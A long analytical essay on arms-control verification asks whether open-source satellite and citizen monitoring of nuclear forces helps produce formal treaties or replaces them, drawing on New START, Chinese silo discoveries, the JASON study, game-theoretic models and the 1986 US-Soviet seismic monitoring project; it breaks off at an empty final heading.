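# Does open-source monitoring lead to formal agreements or replace them?

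## What open-source monitoring is and how it differs from treaty verification

In open-source monitoring, people outside government use publicly or commercially available information to watch an activity without the watched party's consent. University researchers, campaign groups and independent analysts now study missile bases and nuclear plants that only intelligence agencies could once observe. Treaty verification is the narrower task of judging whether a government keeps a promise it has made to others. Both rely heavily on satellite images. It is an open question whether the growth of outside monitoring helps governments agree on verification or gives them a reason to do without it.

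In one example of the first kind of work, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists used commercial satellite images to find a field of missile silos near Hami, in western China (*China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, 2021). Dome shelters stood over at least 14 silos, workers had cleared the soil for 19 more, and the site's grid suggested that it would eventually hold about 110. Weeks earlier, another group had found an estimated 119 silos near Yumen, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. The images could not show whether China would put a missile in every silo, or how many warheads each missile would carry. The Federation therefore estimated that China's intercontinental missiles could carry anywhere from 415 warheads, if every new silo held a missile with one warhead, to more than 875, if every missile carried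 three.

Ten years earlier, in August 2011, ten Russian inspectors arrived at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, which had 24 hours' notice, according to *New START Comes to Minot* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. They came to inspect Minuteman III missiles and their launch facilities under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. On this type of visit, inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the host could cover the reentry vehicles, the casings in which warheads fall back through the atmosphere, but each needed its own cover. The inspectors could then count them without learning anything about their design, and compare the count with the number the host had declared for that missile.

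Monitoring means collecting and analysing information about an activity, whether or not any agreement covers it, as Korda was doing. Verification, to which the Russians were contributing, means judging from monitoring and cooperative measures whether a party is keeping a stated commitment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) calls monitoring a technical process and verification a political one. Even a perfect count of the silos at Hami would not have been verification, because China had accepted no limit on them.

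A written limit is not always enough to make verification possible. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but they never agreed on which warheads counted, and each side declared its own number. At the time they were still inspecting each other's forces under START, the treaty of 1991, but Woolf points out that they could not verify the new limit even with the information from those inspections.

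### The parts of verification

Outsiders can do some parts of verification, such as gathering images and measurements, analysing them and publishing a verdict. Agreed definitions, declarations, inspections and a forum for disputes need the consent of the watched state. States usually give this consent through a treaty, but a state can also offer demonstrative verification, in which it unilaterally proves under a published protocol that it is keeping a pledge.

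National technical means are the part of treaty verification that outsiders can imitate best. These are a state's own intelligence tools, such as reconnaissance satellites, radars and electronic surveillance, used to check other states from outside their territory. Washington and Moscow would run these systems without a treaty, but a treaty makes them work better. START and New START both barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means and from hiding things in ways that impeded verification by them. SALT II, signed in 1979, went further and required bombers that fell under different limits to look different from outside. These promises protected the parties' own satellites, and their wording does not cover commercial operators or research groups.

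Some things cannot be seen from above, however good the camera is. Before START, American analysts estimated Soviet missile production by watching the factories with satellites, but the coverage had gaps and they struggled to tell vehicles that carried treaty-limited missiles from those that did not. START solved this at Votkinsk, the Russian assembly plant, with a fence around the plant and a single gate for anything large enough to hold a missile stage. American inspectors with scales and measuring devices monitored that gate until December 2009.

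Treaty declarations give the other side claims to check. Under New START, each party listed the number, type and location of its missiles, launchers and bombers, and the number of warheads on each deployed missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that every weapon carried a unique identifier and that the owner had to report when it moved one. Outside analysts can estimate a similar list, but the government they are watching has no duty to correct it. Months after analysts found suspected missile silo sites in China in 2021, China had neither confirmed nor denied that they were silos, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*.

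On-site inspection gives foreign or international inspectors access to a facility under agreed rules. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases for operational weapons. Inspecting ten missiles a year is far too little to count a whole arsenal, and Woolf stresses that the visits served to confirm declared data and deter cheating. Even so few inspections can deter, because if one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead, ten random picks would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of hitting at least one. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, argued to the Senate in 2010 that each side would know the other had a real chance of catching a false declaration, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

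The evidence then goes to political leaders, who must decide whether an ambiguous fact amounts to a violation. Their standards have changed over time. In the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it could detect militarily significant cheating early enough to respond. The Reagan administration wanted to catch lesser violations as well. By 2002 the Bush administration saw no need for detailed verification measures in the Moscow Treaty, arguing that neither side had an interest in evading it.

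Outside analysts' findings do reach these decision-makers. The Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* notes that the Pentagon's 2020 report to Congress on Chinese forces credited an outside analyst's earlier silo discovery. But it is still up to the parties to a treaty to make a formal finding of non-compliance and act on it. In 2014, the Nuclear Threat Initiative judged that governments were unprepared for a case in which their private conclusion differed from the one outside experts had published.

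Treaties also need a forum where governments can raise suspected breaches. New START created a Bilateral Consultative Commission for this, and a government that was not satisfied there could adjust its own forces or, in the extreme, leave the treaty. Many of the inspection issues governments have to settle are very small. In one text on the Russian SS-25 missile, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, the United States recorded its understanding that Russia would add measurements, visual checks and seals to the warhead inspections. These were meant to confirm that the cover sat on the front of the missile exactly as it had in an earlier demonstration. A research group that suspects a breach can publish its suspicion, but it has no comparable way to make the other side explain a detail such as the position of a cover.

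### From citizens' reports to satellite analysts

The idea that people outside government should check on weapons is as old as nuclear arms control. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces it to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard, "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?" In the 1950s, Seymour Melman and Lewis Bohn developed a version called "inspection by the people". They believed that the public supported disarmament and would report violations out of moral obligation, and they wanted disarmament agreements to require governments to protect people who reported them. Interest faded as Cold War fears of spying grew and states acquired reconnaissance satellites.

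Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and co-founded the Pugwash disarmament movement, revived the idea in 1992 under the name "societal verification". International inspectors had just discovered that Iraq had run undeclared nuclear work for years, mostly in places their routine visits did not cover. Rotblat concluded that better instruments alone would not be enough, and proposed that a disarmament treaty give citizens both a duty and a protected right to report violations by their own state. Scientists and technicians inside the nuclear complex would notice odd recruitment or purchases, and people living nearby would notice construction, transports and effects on the environment. A "Rotblat clause" along these lines was proposed during the negotiations for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but the negotiators did not agree to it.

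Most open-source analysts today study other countries' weapons, but the work began closer to Rotblat's idea. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, opened its *Nuclear Weapons Databook* series in 1984 with a volume on the United States' own arsenal, and turned to Soviet weapons only in 1989. In the 1990s John Pike's Public Eye project at the Federation of American Scientists pioneered the use of declassified and newly commercial satellite pictures. As the American and Russian arsenals shrank, analysts moved on to countries suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. Al-Sayed and colleagues observe that most of these analysts now work in the United States and Western Europe, and that they look mainly at countries that already worry Washington and its allies. They describe a cycle in which official concern about a country leads analysts to buy images of it, the press reports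 the findings, and the coverage prompts calls for investigation and more images. They warn that this can create distrust, and they favor Rotblat's version. The geographical imbalance matters for treaties because a government that feels singled out may not accept foreign analysts' figures as neutral facts.

The meaning of "societal verification" has also shifted. In 2014 the Nuclear Threat Initiative described it as a process in which states or international organisations use information generated by individuals and expert communities, and expressly excluded asking citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies. The citizen Rotblat had in mind would have had a right under a treaty and close access to the facts, at some personal risk. A satellite analyst abroad runs less risk and needs nobody's permission, but sees mostly roofs, roads and excavations.

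### What the JASON advisers concluded

The US State Department and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, whether open-source material could support a treaty. Its reply, *Open and Crowd-Sourced Data for Treaty Verification* (2014), was favourable but had large reservations. JASON saw open data as a supplement to national technical means. It said the data could be useful for cueing, or directing analysts and government sensors where to look, even before they were fully validated. Governments could also show the data to others, while secrecy rules often prevent them from sharing spy satellite images. JASON's early example was Natanz in Iran, where commercial images helped an independent institute identify a uranium enrichment plant in 2002.

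JASON was most concerned about validating the data. Cheap sensors make crude measurements, but averaging many of them can compensate. If the errors are random and independent, the uncertainty of the average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as many observations cut it by a factor of ten. This does not work when the errors have a common cause. A thousand reposts of one photograph count as one observation, and ten thousand sensors with the same fault will all be wrong in the same way. JASON therefore found that only confirmation from an independent source could reliably validate raw data, and that a single independent confirmation may be enough.

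Deliberate forgery makes this harder, because a forger can also fake the confirming evidence. The background of a picture can help, since it may show where and at what time of day the picture was taken. Usually, though, such details can only show that the picture is consistent with the claim attached to it. The group also warned that one false alarm can do lasting damage to confidence in a treaty.

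JASON considered incentives for gathering data separately from incentives for analyzing it. People already gather a good deal of data because they carry phones and post pictures. Asking them to report on their own government is different, and offering money can backfire, because a public reward for photographs of weapons could make it dangerous to carry a camera near a military site. JASON thought it more promising to give people who already wanted to report the right equipment and a safe way to send what they found. For analysis, it looked to prize contests. When the mining company Goldcorp posted its geological data and offered $575,000 for good places to drill, more than 1,400 geologists took part. Such contests need a clear task and a way to score the answers. A hunt for treaty violations may have neither, and JASON expected that a contest might produce better methods of analysis rather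 than actual detections.

The study's examples are mostly successes, so it is better evidence of what open data might do than of how reliably they do it. JASON recommended a full trial on a politically harmless subject, such as environmental monitoring, to gain experience. It also noted that international agreements embolden citizens to report suspected violations, so a treaty can improve the supply of open information as well as use it.

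### Two claims about later agreements

JASON asked what open data could add to treaties that governments had already made or were negotiating. There are two opposing views of what the same data will do where no treaty exists.

The stepping-stone claim is that open-source monitoring makes a later formal agreement more likely or stronger. Rivals would have less to negotiate if they already shared facts and perhaps a baseline, which is an agreed starting count or measurement for judging later compliance.

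The substitution claim is that open-source monitoring reduces governments' incentive to negotiate verification, because a government that can learn enough from outside would have less reason to bargain for inspections and open its own facilities in return.

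## How outside information could help or replace an agreement

The claim that open-source monitoring leads to formal agreements is most persuasive when two governments would each accept a limit on missiles if the other did. They first have to agree on how many missiles exist, and each distrusts the other's figure. If independent analysts have published counts for years, negotiators can use those counts as a baseline, or at least argue about particular sites instead of totals. They also have less to negotiate about inspectors' access. Anyone can count silos in satellite images, so inspectors only need to check what satellites can't see, such as how many warheads a missile carries.

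Outside monitoring also trains analysts who can later advise a delegation or staff an inspectorate. Someone who has spent years measuring missile shelters will already have had their methods tested in public by critics. Opponents of a deal can also object that the other side would cheat unseen. Once outsiders have repeatedly caught that kind of activity, officials who dislike the deal for other reasons lose this excuse and have to give those reasons.

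Under the substitution argument, a government that already learns most of what it wants from free public information will concede less for a right to inspect, and may stop asking for one. Public pressure for an agreement can weaken too. Voters who see researchers publishing pictures of a rival's missile bases may assume that somebody is dealing with the problem, and officials who would rather not negotiate have no reason to correct them. But nothing guarantees that the information will remain available. The watched government can build a roof over a site, an image company can change its licence terms, or a donor can stop funding the analysts, all without breaking a promise. A treaty could have forbidden this concealment, but governments may have stopped negotiating one by the time the roof is built.

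### Why governments resist inspection

Both claims assume that governments are reluctant to let inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) tries to explain why. Arming is expensive, and two rivals who held back equally could keep the same balance of power for less money. The paper argues that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why they don't, because a government could always prove its compliance by letting the other side look everywhere. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A disclosure cost is the harm a party suffers when verification reveals more than its compliance, and it can be commercial as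 well as military.

In their formal model, one state may try to arm in secret and the other watches. A deal without any inspections can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. W is what the cheating state could expect from a conflict once it was armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left-hand side is what the state risks by cheating. S is the surplus the deal creates, which is the most the other side can offer for compliance. The bracket is the probability that the attempt is revealed, either because it succeeds or because the other side detects it first, which happens with probability τ. A higher τ raises only the left-hand side, so better outside monitoring makes such a deal easier to sustain.

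Inspections raise τ further, but they also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race. A deal is therefore possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is no more than the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman call a deal "open" if it includes cooperative monitoring and "closed" if it does not.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships through the Washington and London naval treaties without any inspections, because battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and press reports were enough to reveal them. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain refused to admit them. The Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had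 dwindled, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an extreme example of the trade-off. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office to confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. The office hid the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

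Better design can sometimes reduce how much secret information inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which were mobile and hard to track by satellite. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. The INF Treaty of 1987 instead allowed inspectors into a single production facility, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others.

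The arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so they are important, but they don't show how often the trade-off was decisive elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman also judge whether the trade-off was "mild" or "severe" largely from what officials believed, and in the Soviet case those beliefs changed at the same time as much else in Soviet politics. The cases are more convincing as evidence of why negotiators chose one kind of limit over another.

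Open-source monitoring can raise τ without admitting inspectors. It may raise it very little for a government with its own reconnaissance satellites, which may already know most of what analysts find. It can add much more for a state without satellites, or for legislators who cannot see classified images. It may also make inspections less risky. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state about which much is already public risks less by allowing inspections, because an inspector has fewer secrets left to find.

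Their naval example supports a mild version of the substitution claim. Spies and newspapers replaced inspections, but they did not replace the treaty.

### When treaties rely on outsiders

Governments sometimes deliberately leave monitoring to others. Inspectors visit nuclear sites under the Nonproliferation Treaty, but most human rights treaty bodies do little more than collect governments' reports on themselves, and in many environmental agreements campaign groups detect violations. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, explains these differences by whether governments want to protect the people a violation would hurt, and whether those people can easily notice violations themselves. Research on the US Congress describes a similar arrangement, in which Congress lets aggrieved citizens and interest groups raise what political scientists call "fire alarms" instead of patrolling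 every agency it oversees.

This makes outside monitoring look like an ordinary part of treaty design, which governments use because it saves them money. But it works best when the victims notice the violation, as a cheated trader does and people threatened by a hidden missile do not. Satellite analysts can partly fill that gap, but they are not victims themselves, and what they watch depends on what interests them and who funds them. Dai also warns against copying a monitoring system from one treaty to another without checking that governments have the same incentives. Campaigners' success in monitoring an environmental agreement is therefore weak evidence that they could monitor an arms treaty.

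### How publicity can backfire

More information can also damage cooperation directly. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, describe two ways exposing violations can weaken a rule. A government that learns many others break the rule will expect less disgrace for breaking it too, and one that learns a neighbour is building nuclear weapons may start its own programme in self-defence.

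In Carnegie and Carson's model, an enforcer sees whether state A has broken the rule and decides whether to tell state B, which cannot see for itself. If the enforcer has enough leverage to make A stop, it gains by publicising the violation. If it lacks that leverage, publicity alerts B to a danger that will continue, and B may respond by breaking the rule as well, so the enforcer has a reason to keep quiet. Carnegie and Carson found this pattern in declassified American documents about other countries' nuclear programmes. US leaders hid violations when they thought a programme was irreversible and would lead others to follow. Otherwise they shared what they knew, to reassure other states and organise punishment. Carnegie and Carson add that frequent concealment can itself undermine confidence that anyone is enforcing the rules.

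Outside analysts take this choice away from the enforcer, because they may publish whether or not anyone can stop the activity. Carnegie and Carson's evidence concerns one enforcer deciding what to do with secret intelligence, so it does not show how governments react when a research group publishes its findings. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that more disclosure always helps. An image of a new weapons site could lead rivals to negotiate, or it could convince a neighbour that it needs the same weapons.

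### Does private effort reduce demand for official action?

Environmental policy offers some experimental evidence on the public side of the substitution claim. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can head off strict laws by adopting modest limits of their own. It reports separate experiments on voters, government officials and activists, who were reached with help from Audubon, an American bird conservation group. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

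*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, suggests a similar trade-off using a theoretical model. When firms can regulate themselves, society saves on administrative costs, but there are delays.

These findings apply only partly to monitoring, because the companies in the experiments had agreed to restrain themselves, and photographing a missile base doesn't commit anyone to restraint. News of the base may alarm voters and make them want a treaty more. A closer parallel would be a government that makes a voluntary pledge and cites outside analysts' findings as proof of compliance. The public might then accept the pledge in place of a treaty, especially if every rival had also made a pledge.

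### A worked example

The two claims can both be true, as in this invented example. Suppose two governments are considering a mutual limit. Either would gain 40 by cheating and lose 100 if caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection reaches 0.4, because the expected loss (0.4 × 100) then equals the gain. The agreement is worth 20 to each side if both comply. Outside monitoring supplies some of the detection without requiring either side to disclose anything. Intrusive verification can supply the rest, but each side loses 8 through disclosure for every 0.1 it adds to the probability of detection.

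| Detection by outsiders | What inspections must add | Cost to each side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 24 | No deal, because the cost exceeds the 20 gained |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 12 | A deal with inspections, worth 8 to each side |
| 0.45 | Nothing | 0 | A bare pledge holds, worth 20 to each side |
| 0.25, but governments believe 0.45 | 0.15, but they add nothing | 0 | Cheating pays, with an expected gain of 40 − 25 = 15 |

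Up to a point, more outside monitoring makes inspections more likely. When the level of outside monitoring is below 0.15, inspections are too burdensome for governments to accept. Between 0.15 and 0.4 they become acceptable, as in the stepping-stone claim. Above 0.4 governments drop inspections, which fits the substitution claim, but they lose nothing because they keep the benefit of the limit and avoid the disclosure that inspections require. Substitution does harm only when governments wrongly think that outside monitoring is sufficient.

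Smaller errors matter too. If outside detection is really 0.25 but governments believe it is 0.35, they will add inspections that contribute only 0.05. Total detection is then 0.30, and cheating is still worthwhile. Governments can protect themselves by adding more verification than they think they need, but with outside detection at 0.25, an extra margin of 0.1 would use up the deal's remaining value.

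The example adds the probabilities of detection by outsiders and by inspectors, but in practice inspectors would sometimes catch what outsiders had already caught. If the two were statistically independent, inspections would need a detection probability of 0.2, at a cost of 16, to raise the total from the outside level of 0.25 to 0.4. The deal would still hold, but by a smaller margin.

A more serious simplification is that the penalty for being caught is 100 no matter who detects the violation. A government can dismiss an analyst's report more easily than a finding by inspectors it has admitted itself. If exposure by outsiders carried a penalty of only 50, an outside detection rate of 0.45 would mean an expected penalty of 22.5, well short of the 40 needed to deter. A government that wants to rely on outside monitoring has to consider both how often it would detect violations and what would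 happen after they were exposed.

### Whose facts are shared?

The claim that open-source monitoring is a stepping stone to formal agreements depends on rivals accepting the same evidence, and they might not, for two reasons. The first is that most analysts are Western and look mainly at their own governments' rivals. A Chinese or Iranian official can accept that every published image is genuine and still object to the selection. If analysts map one country's missile sites in detail and pay much less attention to its rival's, their work will make the first country look like the problem, even if it contains no errors.

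Openness creates an imbalance in the other direction, because a country with a free press, published budgets and privately owned industry reveals much more to outsiders. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials in the Cold War thought their country's openness put them at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union. The United States therefore favoured cooperative monitoring, and the Soviet Union resisted it. Coe and Vaynman expect two open adversaries to reach agreements more easily than a pair that includes a closed one.

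Suppose, in the worked example, that outsiders would catch the open country's cheating with probability 0.45 but the closed country's with only 0.10. The open country has nothing more to reveal and gains 20 from a deal. The closed country would also gain 20 but lose 24 from the inspections it would have to accept, so it refuses. The deal would still create a joint gain of 16, and the open country could rescue it by conceding something worth more than 4 on another issue. But its politicians would then have to explain why they had made concessions to get a rival to be as transparent as their own country already was.

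Defenders of open-source work reply that anyone can check it. An analyst who publishes coordinates, image dates and the rule for identifying a silo lets critics in any country repeat the count. A foreign ministry that distrusts an American researcher can buy an image of the same place and have its own experts look. Intelligence agencies rarely give their rivals this chance to check, and it is a good answer to suspicions of forgery or careless counting.

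Repeating a count of one country's silos does less to answer the complaint about selection, because it provides no information about the other country's silos. Analysts could answer that complaint by applying the same published method to both countries, or by working with colleagues from the country they are studying. The difference between open and closed societies is harder to remove. Satellites reduce it for large outdoor construction, but they cannot replace the budget documents and company filings that a closed state does not publish.

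### If interest in restraint decides

A third view is that both claims give information too much importance, and that whether governments agree to limits depends on whether they want restraint. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) treats why adversaries negotiate at all as a question that comes before the technical problem of proving compliance. Daley (2026) makes the same point about AI agreements in the essay *Proving the Negative*, writing that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

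The most sceptical writers think this interest is usually missing. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its opponents want to overturn it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It also complains that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If that is right, the penalty of 100 in the worked example is too high, and better detection will do little to deter violations.

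Arms control between rivals with opposed aims is not impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union had such aims in 1987, and they still eliminated a whole class of missiles. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) offers an explanation for such deals that does not rely on verification. It argues that the superpowers used arms control to serve a shared interest in containing challenges to their joint dominance of the international system, because both feared those challenges could lead to war between them.

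Coe and Vaynman's position is almost the reverse of Trachtenberg's. In their model, if inspections carried no security risk, the two sides would always find a deal, however hostile they were, because perfect monitoring would remove the need for trust. This holds only if the watching state is willing to make concessions in return for restraint. A government that regards any concession as a reward for aggression will not make them, however good the monitoring is.

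The interwar treaties give some support to each side of this dispute. The same governments limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft and armies, plausibly because battleships were easier to check from outside. Battleships were no easier to hide by the mid-1930s, but political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon the limits. Outside information could not preserve the treaties once governments no longer wanted them.

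### What to look for in a real case

If open-source monitoring is a stepping stone to formal agreements, we would expect negotiators to use outsiders' figures or methods and to narrow their demands for access to what outsiders cannot see. We would also expect officials to stop arguing that a limit is impossible to verify, or to lose that argument when they make it, and people trained in outside monitoring to become advisers or inspectors. The most persuasive evidence would be an agreement that followed a clear improvement in outside monitoring while relations between the parties stayed much the same.

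If open-source monitoring is replacing formal agreements, governments that once wanted inspections should be losing interest in them as the monitoring improves. Officials should be citing that monitoring when they drop a proposal, cut an inspection budget or let a treaty lapse, and public campaigns for an agreement should be weakening. Showing that the substitution does harm would also require a violation that outside monitors missed and inspectors would probably have caught.

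If political interest decides whether governments make and keep agreements, we would expect agreements to begin and end with changes of leadership, alliances or military advantage, even when the available information stays the same. We would also expect governments to quote outside findings mainly to support positions they already held.

Most often, outsiders watch an activity for years and no treaty follows. This case is also the hardest to interpret, because the outside information may have replaced a treaty, or governments may never have been interested in one. Telling these apart requires knowing whether the governments wanted inspections before the outside information arrived, and what reasons they gave, preferably in private, for giving up on them.

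## Seismic monitoring and the nuclear test ban

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could investigate on site. Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington insisted on at least seven. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reported a complete impasse. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed with Britain that summer, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

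### Why seismology left room for doubt

Underground explosions and earthquakes both send out seismic waves. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how little anyone knew about telling them apart when Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in 1958 to design a monitoring network. There had been only one fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton American shot called RAINIER. The experts accepted only one method, checking whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so all distant stations should record an upward jolt, while an earthquake should push the ground down at some of them. If the signal is weak, background noise hides the first jolt. Western delegates also pointed out that switching a few wires at a station would make an upward jolt register as a downward one, so that an explosion looked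 like an earthquake. They would therefore not rely on stations that Soviet staff ran alone.

New American data then made the problem look worse. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a 5-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity, a trick known as decoupling, would make its signal up to 300 times weaker. When the United States exploded a bomb in a New Mexico salt bed in 1961, seismologists estimated its depth at 130 kilometres. The real depth was about 350 metres, and because of this error the rules then proposed would have classified the test as an earthquake.

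Better data narrowed the dispute. American seismologists cut their estimate of large shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union from 100 a year to about 40, and Washington reduced the number of inspections it wanted from 20 to between eight and ten, and then to seven. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman*, the Soviet ambassador said in December 1962 that only the number of inspections still divided the two sides.

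Wiesner thought he could solve this by setting a separate quota for the region with the most earthquakes. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, where inspectors would find few secrets. He suggested 15 inspections over five years anywhere in the Soviet Union and another 10 in the Kurils, with annual limits. Khrushchev could then say he had kept to an average of three a year for the country as a whole, while the United States could make as many as seven visits in a single year. But Wiesner admitted that he did not know whether Moscow wanted a ban.

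Daley argues that three and seven inspections were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and the memo supports this. Washington had considered dropping to five or six, but Wiesner objected that Moscow would probably refuse those too. Domestic politics mattered too. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban even if the two governments had agreed on a number. The Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded an extensive programme of underground tests before they would support the limited treaty, and a comprehensive ban would have ended such tests.

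By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. They were helped by a worldwide network of about 125 standardized stations that the US government had set up, mostly abroad. No comprehensive ban followed for almost thirty years, which suggests that a lack of information was not the main obstacle in the talks.

### The private agreement of 1986

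In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit and argued that nobody could verify a complete ban. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and asked the United States to do the same.

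That October the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told his American colleague Frank von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners put seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the participants call this an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy. In his memoir *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), von Hippel recalls telling Velikhov the following April that he had found people who were interested. Velikhov proposed inviting them to Moscow.

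The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the campaign group that published the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, signed an agreement with the Academy on 28 May 1986. The agreement provided for three seismic stations around each country's main test site, initially for one year. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban. The group also hoped to improve estimates of how powerful each country's tests were. It expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year and hired university seismologists to do the work.

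The Soviet government had consented to this monitoring, so it was not open-source in the strict sense. It was closer to demonstrative verification, with foreign scientists helping a government show that it was not testing. The CPSU Central Committee officially backed the project on 9 July, the day the Americans set up their first station (*CPSU CC Resolution*, 1986). It also told its propaganda department to arrange publicity, including an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda*. The memo behind this decision carried the names of the defence minister and the head of the nuclear weapons ministry. According to Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian history of the episode, *The Soviet-American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (2018), both ministries opposed agreements with Washington on monitoring tests. Gorbachev's government evidently wanted the stations enough to override the ministries'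 opposition.

The stations stood at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site. The first instruments were portable and sat on the surface. In 1987 the team replaced them with more sensitive ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there was much less noise. The stations recorded the natural seismic background, blasts at local mines and a few chemical explosions of 10 or 20 tons, which the scientists set off to calibrate the equipment. Amramina and Pilipenko report that three such stations could detect explosions down to about 0.01 kilotons and locate them to within three to five kilometres.

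They also describe a scheduled explosion in Kazakhstan. Two minutes before it was due, the seismograph needle began to move, and many of those watching assumed it had gone off early. A seismologist from San Diego immediately recognised a distant earthquake, probably in the western Pacific. The explosion came on time, and its first wave reached the station about 25 seconds later.

The Americans could not enter the test site or record Soviet nuclear tests. NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reported that when the Soviet moratorium ended in February 1987, Soviet officials ordered them to switch off their equipment for at least three days. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who had conceived the project, had asked Gorbachev in person to let the equipment keep running. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests* reported that the Soviets refused. The Soviets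 ordered a shutdown before each test that spring, so an NRDC lawyer began telling reporters to expect a test within days of each order.

So the stations could confirm a pause in Soviet testing only for as long as the Soviet government chose to continue it. They still showed that the government would let foreigners work near one of its most secret sites, which few people in Washington had expected.

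### How Washington responded

The Reagan administration made the return visit difficult. Soviet seismologists came to the United States in November 1986 to choose locations for stations around the Nevada test site, but the government would let them see the candidate locations only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX. The administration preferred this method of measuring a test's yield, which used a sensor buried close to the bomb. The Soviets replied that seismologists were the wrong delegation for that, and chose the locations from documents. The stations in Nevada and California began work in early 1988, with Soviet instruments alongside American ones.

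Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised the project publicly, though NRDC reported quiet help from elsewhere in the government. Congress was friendlier, and on 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. NRDC credited its project with the vote, saying that Les Aspin and other moderates had seen the agreement as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. As a campaign group, NRDC had reason to exaggerate its influence, but its claim is at least specific and dates from the same year. The Senate had not agreed to the cut-off, and negotiators from the two chambers dropped it just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October.

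### How a permitted test could look like a violation

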